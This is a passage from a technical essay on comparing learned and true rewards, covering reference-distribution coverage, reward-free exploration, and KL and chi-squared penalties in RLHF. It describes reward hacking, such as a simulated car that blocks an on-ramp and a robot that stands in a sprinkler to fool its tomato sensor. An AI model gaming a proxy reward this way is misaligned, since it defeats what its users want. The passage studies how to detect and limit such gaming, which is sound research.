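Covering every policy also takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding, for each state, the policy most likely to reach it. But none of that work depends on the rewards being compared, so somebody could do it once for an environment and reuse the result for every later comparison.

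### What the usual choices cover

For example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 41 squares and can step left or right. A step into an end wall leaves it where it is. The user wants it at the right end, but the learned reward draws it to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the common choices of D have very different values of K.

| Reference distribution | K | What it requires |
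|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of both optimal policies | 2 | Training on both rewards |
| Uniform over the 82 possible transitions | 10 | A list of states and the dynamics |
| Half expert rollouts, half uniform over the 82 | 20 | Both of these, and an expert |
| Uniform over all 3,362 triples | 409 | A list of states |
| Rollouts of a random policy | 7,400 | A simulator |
| Expert rollouts | infinite | An expert |

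The uniform distribution covers all triples but puts 98% of its probability on transitions the agent can't make. Covering these transitions is useful only if the dynamics might change, and differences between the rewards on them can dominate the distance.

Random rollouts include only transitions the simulator allows, but they cover distant states poorly. In a corridor of 11 squares, K is only 33, but it grows by about 44% for every extra square between the start and the end. These figures assume that later steps count less, as in the occupancy measure. If rollouts last thousands of steps and every step counts equally, the random walk spreads evenly over the corridor and K falls to about 10. That works only where the agent can wander back from anywhere. In Kakade and Langford's line of states, where most actions lead backwards, no practical rollout is long enough.

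Expert rollouts cost little if demonstrations already exist, but as Mirage showed, they can miss the place where the learned reward takes the agent.

Using an existing dataset requires no new data collection, but its coverage depends on who collected it and why. The most convenient dataset is often the one used to fit the learned reward, but the learned reward is least reliable where that dataset has gaps.

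Mixtures are a cheap form of insurance. If a source has weight w in a mixture, then for any policy the mixture's K is at most that source's K divided by w. Giving half the weight to expert rollouts and half to a uniform distribution therefore at most doubles the better of the two constants for each policy. Pooling two sources doesn't help with places that neither reaches, though. (The mixture that exposed Mirage in PointMaze was different because it switched policies in the middle of a rollout.)

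I would be tempted to call the uniform distribution over possible transitions the winner, and in small environments it usually is.

Nobody can list every state in a large environment, such as all the camera images a robot might see. The states then have to come from running policies, so choosing the reference distribution means choosing which policies to run.

### Sampling from policies that are already trained

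Sometimes the optimal policies exist before the comparison starts. In Pareto inverse reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues already have a policy for each of the m earlier rewards when they begin to learn a new reward. They draw equal batches from those policies' datasets to compute the EPIC distances.

This is a good source because of their Lemma 1. If D is the equal mixture of m distributions, then the relaxed Wasserstein distance from each of them to D is zero for any α ≥ m. As with two policies, m · D is at least as large as each distribution, so no probability has to move. In a finite MDP, K ≤ m.

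Two gaps separate the lemma from the regret bound. The lemma concerns whole distributions, but Kim and colleagues apply it at each time step separately. At the first step, "always go to A" is certain to make the transition from B to A. Mixing its occupancy measure equally with that of a policy that shares none of its transitions gives that transition a probability of only 0.05, so α would have to be 20 instead of 2. Averaging over time steps first, as in the weaker coverage condition, solves this problem if the samples carry discounted weights. If all T steps of a trajectory count equally, α = m(1 − γ)T is enough, which is 20 for two policies, 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99.

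The other gap is the Wasserstein term for the new reward's policy, which the mixture does not cover. The method trains this policy alongside the reward and already records its transitions, so they could easily be added to D as one more equal share. Once the policy is optimal for the new reward, this would make its Wasserstein term vanish too, with α = m + 1.

The experiments don't show how much the sampling matters. Kim and colleagues tried other reward distances but did not vary D.

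### Exploring before any reward is known

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that must explore before it learns which rewards to optimise. The data it gathers must serve any reward, as must a reusable D.

For each state s and time step h, their algorithm sets up an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else, then runs a standard learning algorithm on it. The learned policies are good at reaching s at that step. Their algorithm then changes these policies to act at random when they arrive, so that the data include every action in s. After doing this for every state and step, it repeatedly picks one of the collected policies at random, runs it and records the trajectory.

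The guarantee excludes states that are almost impossible to reach. A state is δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy reaches a significant state and takes a given action there with more than 2SAH times the probability of that state-action pair under the recorded data's distribution. If the environment stays the same, next-state probabilities cancel in the ratio, so 2SAH is also a coverage constant for whole transitions. The bound still holds when the steps are pooled into a single D, provided the policy's distribution is averaged over steps in the same way.

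For a 3 × 3 gridworld with five actions and ten steps, 2SAH is 900, compared with 45 for a uniform D over the state-action pairs. So exploration isn't worthwhile when someone can list the states, but it helps when the reachable states can only be found by interacting with the environment.

In theory, the exploration phase also needs a large number of episodes, on the order of S³AH⁵/δ. For this gridworld with δ = 0.01, that is tens of billions before constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case count, and an ordinary learner would reach the nine squares far sooner. Jin and colleagues also prove that preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes as learning a good policy for one known reward. The extra episodes are needed to learn the transition probabilities well enough to plan with them. A reward comparison does no planning, so it may not need the extra episodes.

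Leaving out the insignificant states is safe in their setting because rewards lie between 0 and 1, but learned rewards may fall outside that range. Suppose an action gives no reward itself but has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a state where the learned reward is 10 million. Its expected learned reward is then 10 per attempt, so an agent may keep taking it while the user gets nothing from it. Capping the learned reward removes this problem.

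Later work extends reward-free exploration to environments with too many states to list. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) treats linear MDPs, where the dynamics are linear in known features of each state and action, and gives the agent an artificial reward for exploring. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) instead collects trajectories that cover the feature space, requiring less coverage in directions that are hard to reach. It concludes that not knowing the reward makes learning no harder in this setting.

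Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, look for a mixture of policies, called a policy cover, that covers every other policy on average. For a policy with distribution d, their measure of how well D covers it is

Ψ = E_d[d / (D + εd)],

where ε is a small number. With ε = 0, this is the χ² divergence plus 1. With ε above 0, it stays finite even if D misses some transitions completely.

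This gives a bound that does not need shared support. Let g be any error between 0 and B, and write w for the ratio d / (D + εd), so that d = (D + εd)w. The average error under the policy is then E_D[wg] + ε · E_d[wg]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the first term, and g ≤ B limits the second, so

E_d[g] ≤ √(Ψ · E_D[g²]) + εBΨ.

Amortila and colleagues have an extra factor of 2 before the square root, which is unnecessary in this derivation. For a reward comparison, g is the difference between the two standardised rewards, and the square root of E_D[g²] is twice the EPIC distance.

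Suppose D matches a policy except for 0.1% of the policy's transitions, which D never draws. Then K and χ² are both infinite. But with ε = 0.001, Ψ is about 2 and the last term is about 0.002B, so a few missed transitions do little harm as long as the gap has a reasonable limit B. If D misses the policy entirely, Ψ is 1/ε and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most B. The bound is therefore no help against a reward like Mirage, whose policy goes to the place that D misses and stays there.

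Restricting D to mixtures of policies can give worse coverage than allowing any distribution, but the loss is limited. Amortila and colleagues prove that the best mixture has a worst-case Ψ no larger than the smallest K that any distribution can achieve for the same policies.

When the dynamics are known, ordinary training methods can build a cover. Each round trains a policy on a reward that is high where the earlier policies seldom went, then adds that policy to the mixture. Each time step takes 1/ε rounds, so a finer cover, with a smaller ε, requires more training. In experiments, the objective made standard algorithms explore widely, but the resulting covers were not used to compare rewards.

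### Adding the trained policy's transitions

A less demanding approach is to check only the transitions that a policy trained on the learned reward visits. One computes the distance under a broad reference distribution D, trains a policy on the learned reward, mixes the policy's transitions into D and computes the distance again.

Adding the trained policy's transitions to D can reveal a larger difference between two rewards, as with the toy reward that adds 3 for staying in C. Its distance from the true reward was 0.15 when D was uniform over the six transitions that end in A or B. The trained policy goes to C and stays there, and when its transitions make up half of D, the distance rises to 0.86.

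Kim and colleagues do something similar over up to 11 rounds of training, drawing each round's samples from the previous round's policies. Their results were worse without the repeated rounds, but this is weak evidence for updating D, because the rounds also change how the rewards are learned.

Adding the trained policy's transitions to D mainly helps find places where the learned reward is too high. In the earlier example, D contained only arrivals in B and C, and the learned reward undervalued A. The trained policy stayed in B, so adding its transitions would leave the distance at 0. Expert rollouts help find these errors because they show where the agent should have gone.

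Training may also fail to find the optimal policy. One run may miss a falsely high reward that takes a long detour to reach, and a longer run may find it later, so several runs with different starting points are safer than one. The trained policy is also specific to one environment, so a new policy must be trained if the dynamics change.

If developers use the new transitions to correct the learned reward, its optimal policy may move to another place where the learned reward is too high, and they have to repeat the process. Each round might correct only one of the 59,049 leaves in Chen and Jiang's tree. Developers can reasonably stop when the newly trained policy makes only transitions that D already covers well and the distance is still small.

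By then, most of the saving in computation is gone, but the updated D is still useful for finding the transitions where the rewards differ and for checking later versions of the reward without retraining.

### What to report with a distance

A distance means little without a precise description of D. "Random rollouts" is too vague, because in the corridor K was 7,400 or 10 depending on the length of the rollouts and the weight given to each step. The description should also include D_S and D_A, and whether any of the data was used to train the reward.

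The report should name the dynamics in which people intend to use the reward. Readers could then see, for example, that the distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff assumes every move succeeds.

Measuring the distance under several choices of D is more informative than using only one, particularly if one choice is broad and another includes a policy trained on the learned reward. A large difference between these distances is itself a warning. Reporting only the smallest distance would be misleading, since a narrow enough D can make almost any two rewards look alike. The smallest regret bound, however, is valid if the values of K are known, because each bound holds for its own D and K.

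K is usually unknown, but samples can show that it is large. If none of n draws from D fall in a region, D's probability for that region is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, a trained policy might make 30% of its transitions in a region that never appears among 10,000 draws. D's probability for that region is then below about 0.0003, so K for that policy is at least about 1,000. A small ratio is less conclusive because a better-trained policy may visit other regions. If D is finite and its probabilities are known, K is at most 1 divided by the smallest probability. A report can give both this upper limit and the lower limit from samples.

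## What is guaranteed when the policy is kept close to the reference distribution?

One can cover the policy that a learned reward produces either by broadening D or by keeping the policy where D already has plenty of probability. Developers of language models mostly do the second, through the KL penalty in RLHF. D is then the distribution of answers from the base model, the one that training starts from. Penalizing moves away from D can keep the density ratio small without knowledge of the optimal policies. But this guarantees only an improvement on the base model, and the regret may still be large.

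### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a learned or hand-written reward R̃ an r-correlated proxy for the true reward R if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over a base policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for R̃ has a lower true return than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while everyone drives normally. But a car trained to maximise average speed parks on the on-ramp, so the highway traffic never slows for merging cars and the cars stuck behind it never arrive.

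Write π₀ for the base policy, J and J̃ for a policy's average reward per step under R and R̃, and σ and σ̃ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. For every policy π that π₀ covers, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ ≥ (1/r) · [(J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the divergence of π's occupancy measure from π₀'s. The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. Under π₀ the remainder has mean 0 and standard deviation √(1 − r²), and the Cauchy–Schwarz step used earlier for the χ² regret bound limits its average under π. The policy that is best for the user appears nowhere in the bound, so D does not have to cover it.

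This suggests training on J̃(π) minus a penalty of σ̃√(1 − r²) times √χ². If the trained policy's penalised score is higher than the base policy's, its true return must be higher too.

In the earlier example, the base model gives a harmful answer to the prompt one time in a million, and the learned reward scores that answer at 17. Suppose that half the base model's answers are good and worth 1, that the rest, including the harmful one, are worth 0, and that the learned reward is otherwise correct. Then r is 0.9994 and the penalty's coefficient is 0.017. The best policy under this penalty gives good answers 99.7% of the time and the harmful one 0.3% of the time. With a KL penalty, no coefficient raises the share of good answers above 63%. If the coefficient is small, the policy gives mostly the harmful answer, as before, and if it is large, the policy stays close to the base model.

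Nobody knows r. A sample of 10,000 answers would almost certainly contain no harmful one, so the estimate of r would be 1 and the formula would give a penalty of zero. The value of r also depends on how bad the rare answer is. If the harmful answer were worth −1,000 instead of 0, r would fall to 0.42 and the coefficient would have to be 27 times larger.

The bound can also be too cautious, because r reflects differences between the rewards that no policy can exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a covered policy improves on π₀ under both rewards, but the bound is never above zero. In one case, with r = 0.5, two-thirds of prompts have two possible answers, with true rewards of 1 and −1 and proxy rewards of 1 and 0, and π₀ picks each answer half the time. The remaining prompts have only one possible answer, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. Always picking the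 better answer raises the average true reward from 0 to 0.67, but the bound for this policy is −0.6 standard deviations.

Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards fixes this case. It leaves the comparison between policies unchanged, raises r to 1 and makes the bound exact. Canonicalisation has a similar effect for tasks with many steps, but *Correlated Proxies* doesn't use it. Without canonicalisation, the true reward in the toy MDP and its harmlessly shaped copy have a correlation of −0.49 when the agent acts at random.

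### Why KL controls the density ratio less well

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. A rare answer can therefore become much more likely while the KL divergence stays small. Suppose the trained model gives some answer 5% of the time and the base model gives it once in 20 billion draws. The density ratio for that answer is a billion and √χ² is about 7,000, but the KL divergence is only about 1.

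*The Importance of Online Data* makes the same point in general terms. If a policy has a KL divergence of ε from the base model and gives some answer with probability p, its density ratio on that answer can be as large as about exp(ε/p). A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that an error that is small under D will also be small under the trained policy.

Which distributions the penalty compares also matters. RLHF penalises changes in action probabilities, but small changes in these can add up to a large change in how much time the agent spends in each state. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and has a 1% chance per step of leaving it permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends half its discounted time in the good state. If the chance of leaving rises to 2%, that share falls to 34%, although the KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004.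 Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for almost any penalty on the average divergence between action distributions, there is an environment where the penalised score rises and the true return falls below the base policy's.

The problem comes partly from averaging the action KL. Its discounted sum over steps is never less than the KL divergence between occupancy measures. In the example, the sum is 0.13 and the divergence between the occupancy measures of the two states is 0.06. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the action and occupancy divergences are equal.

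### How the penalties performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns, an insulin controller whose proxy prioritises the cost of insulin, a gridworld where a robot can stand in a sprinkler and see every tomato as watered, and RLHF on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They estimated the occupancy ratios with a classifier trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

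| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as actions |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |
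| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

Occupancy penalties do better than action penalties in all four settings where the two differ, and by a wide margin for insulin. With occupancies of states and actions together, χ² consistently does better than KL, but mostly by a small amount. With state-only occupancies in the pandemic simulator, KL (−10.24) does better than χ² (−10.68).

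These results use each method's best coefficient, and finding it required the true reward. In the traffic simulator, setting the χ² coefficient to a quarter of its best value gave −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty. Someone who doesn't know r can still use σ̃ as the coefficient, since √(1 − r²) is never above 1. That gave −1.85 in traffic, worse than the best setting but better than the base policy.

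The RLHF test is weaker evidence about what people want because its "true" reward was a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's answers with the base model's. The median win rate was 52.8% with χ² and 51.5% with KL. The worst of the five KL runs won 11.9% of comparisons, while the worst χ² run won 52.0%.

### Being pessimistic about the reward instead

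A penalty on distance from the reference distribution D treats all departures alike, even where the data determine the reward well. Pessimistic methods penalise only uncertainty in the reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows why this difference can matter, using an example with four actions whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The reward is linear in known features of the actions. People compare actions 1 and 2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 in the other.

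Human choices are noisy under the Bradley–Terry model, so there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours action 2 over action 3. The best-fitting reward then ranks actions 1 and 2 above the others, and a policy that maximises it loses about 1. The expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n, because there is always only one comparison between the bad pair and the rest.

A pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that is reasonably consistent with the data and scores each policy under the one least favorable to it. In this example, its loss shrinks as 1/√n, even though nobody compared the best action, action 4, with anything. The features make action 4's advantage over action 3 equal to action 1's advantage over action 2, and people compared actions 1 and 2 n − 1 times. A penalty on distance from the actions in the data would have ruled out action 4.

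Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks, and to comparisons of whole trajectories. Their algorithm keeps the reward functions whose likelihood is close to the maximum. It subtracts the average reward of fixed reference trajectories from each policy's return, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case result across those reward functions. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Adding a constant to every trajectory's reward would leave the data equally likely but change a policy's worst-case return.

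Their coverage coefficient also works with differences. For a candidate reward r, let e be the error in the predicted gap between two trajectories:

e(τ, τ′) = [r*(τ) − r*(τ′)] − [r(τ) − r(τ′)],

where r* is the true reward. The coefficient for a policy π is the largest value, over all candidate rewards, of

E[e(τ, τ′)] / √E_data[e²],

or 0 if that value is negative. In the numerator, τ comes from π and τ′ from the reference trajectories. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes the same coefficient for language models, with answers to a prompt in place of trajectories.

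In the four-action example, with action 3 as the reference, the coefficient is √(n/(n − 1)), or nearly 1, for action 4 and about √n for action 1. Since the fitting error shrinks only as 1/√n, enough data will give an accurate estimate of the value of action 4, but no amount will do so for action 1. The ordinary density ratio would be infinite for action 4, because that action never appears in the data.

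This weaker kind of coverage depends on the true reward being among the candidates. When it is defined over whole trajectories, it also loses the benefit of the smaller density ratios of single transitions. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that learning from comparisons of whole trajectories can require stronger coverage than learning from rewards observed at every step. When people compare single actions instead, coverage of pairs of state-action pairs can be enough, under some further assumptions.

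Finding the pessimistic policy is computationally hard in general. Zhu and colleagues see the usual RLHF penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data. The substitute is crude because the penalty doesn't account for how uncertain the reward model's estimate is for a given answer.

### Coverage in language-model fine-tuning

Whether a method samples from the model during training affects how much coverage it needs. Online RLHF samples answers from the current policy to score and penalise them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the recorded comparisons, without a reward model or sampling. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, while a weaker condition is enough for online RLHF.

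Global coverage means the base model covers every policy, so one constant must bound the ratio of any policy's probability for an answer to the base model's. This constant is at least the number of possible answers, because a policy could always give the answer that is least likely under the base model. For answers of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10⁹⁴. A weaker condition bounds the ratio only for policies within some KL divergence of the base model.

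DPO can fail without global coverage because its loss depends only on answers in the data. Suppose the base model gives only two answers, so the data compares only those two. A policy that gives a third answer 98% of the time, and splits the other 2% between the two in the right proportion, fits the data as well as one that never gives the third answer, but the first policy's KL divergence from the base model is infinite. Online RLHF would detect the problem as soon as it sampled the third answer. The paper proposes Hybrid Preference Optimization, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO. On a summarisation task, it scores better than plain DPO when judged by GPT-4 and has lower KL divergence.

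The separation may help explain why online methods often do better in practice, but real networks also generalise to answers they haven't seen, which can help or hurt. With finitely many answers, the weaker condition always holds for some finite limit on the ratio, but by the exponential formula above, that limit can be too large to guarantee anything useful.

Best-of-N sampling needs no penalty, because N already limits the density ratio. If no two answers have the same score, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1, or roughly N/2, and one can substitute it into the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. For a single prompt with normally distributed scores and r = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement peaks at 0.71 standard deviations when N is about 10 and falls to zero by N = 60.

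The actual improvement may well continue after that, as it does when the true reward and the score are jointly normal. But a guarantee for every kind of error must also hold in Huang and colleagues' worst case, where regret is at least 0.17√N times the reward model's error. Their proof relies on an answer that the base model gives with probability at least 3/N, so N draws include it more than 95% of the time.

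### Fixed test sets and the policy's own answers

Developers often choose between reward models by their accuracy on a public test set, which is another fixed reference distribution. *RewardBench* (2024) contains chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and measures how often a reward model scores the preferred one higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores now correlate with worse results after RLHF. It introduces a larger benchmark, with 18,593 prompts to RewardBench's 2,985, which its designers checked against models they had trained with RLHF.

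The test can be useful despite a negative correlation among the top models. Those models have similar scores, and a test can separate good reward models from bad ones even if it can't rank the best ones. However, a developer choosing from a leaderboard wants to know how the best ones rank.

*RewardBench 2* reports a high correlation with downstream performance, and reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The lower scores may come from the format rather than from harder questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 1,865 cases, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones, except in a subset about ties. Guessing therefore scores 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that ranked the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would score 73% on the new format.

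Even a good benchmark measures only the reward model, while the outcome also depends on how far training goes. The five KL runs of Laidlaw and colleagues had win rates ranging from 11.9% to 53.8%, but they used the same reward model and coefficient, so no test of the reward model alone could have distinguished them.

Testing a proxy reward on the policy's own outputs can reveal failures that testing on the base policy's outputs misses. In all five settings studied, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, so every proxy would have passed a test there. The correlation broke down on the behaviour of policies trained on the proxy without a penalty. This is good evidence that the two kinds of test can disagree, but it doesn't measure how well either predicts results across many reward models. Testing on the policy's outputs also requires new judgements each time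 the policy changes, whereas a fixed test set can be reused without them.

### The cost of staying close

A guarantee of this kind compares the trained policy with policies that the data cover. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues allows any reference policy in place of the optimal one, and Zhan and colleagues also let the user choose the target policy. If the best answer never appears in the data and nothing else in the data indicates its value, neither result guarantees that the trained policy will find it.

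Even when the data do not cover the optimal policy, an algorithm can sometimes guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of two answers worth 0.6 and 0, while a third answer worth 1 never appears. With enough data, a learner can find the 0.6 answer, which is twice as good as the collecting policy's average of 0.3, though it can't be sure of finding the third. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic when it states that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement if the data do not cover the optimal policy.

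The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues has a similar limit. Their Lemma A.2 implies that the bound can certify an improvement of no more than 0.63√χ² standard deviations of the true reward when r = 0.9, and no more than 0.27√χ² when r = 0.5. With r = 0.5, it can certify a gain of two standard deviations only if the policy's χ² is at least 56, which is a long way from the base policy.

In the experiments, the reward lost by staying close to the base policy depended heavily on what that policy was. For insulin, training with the occupancy χ² penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, where the base policy imitated a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used, it closed only 11%.
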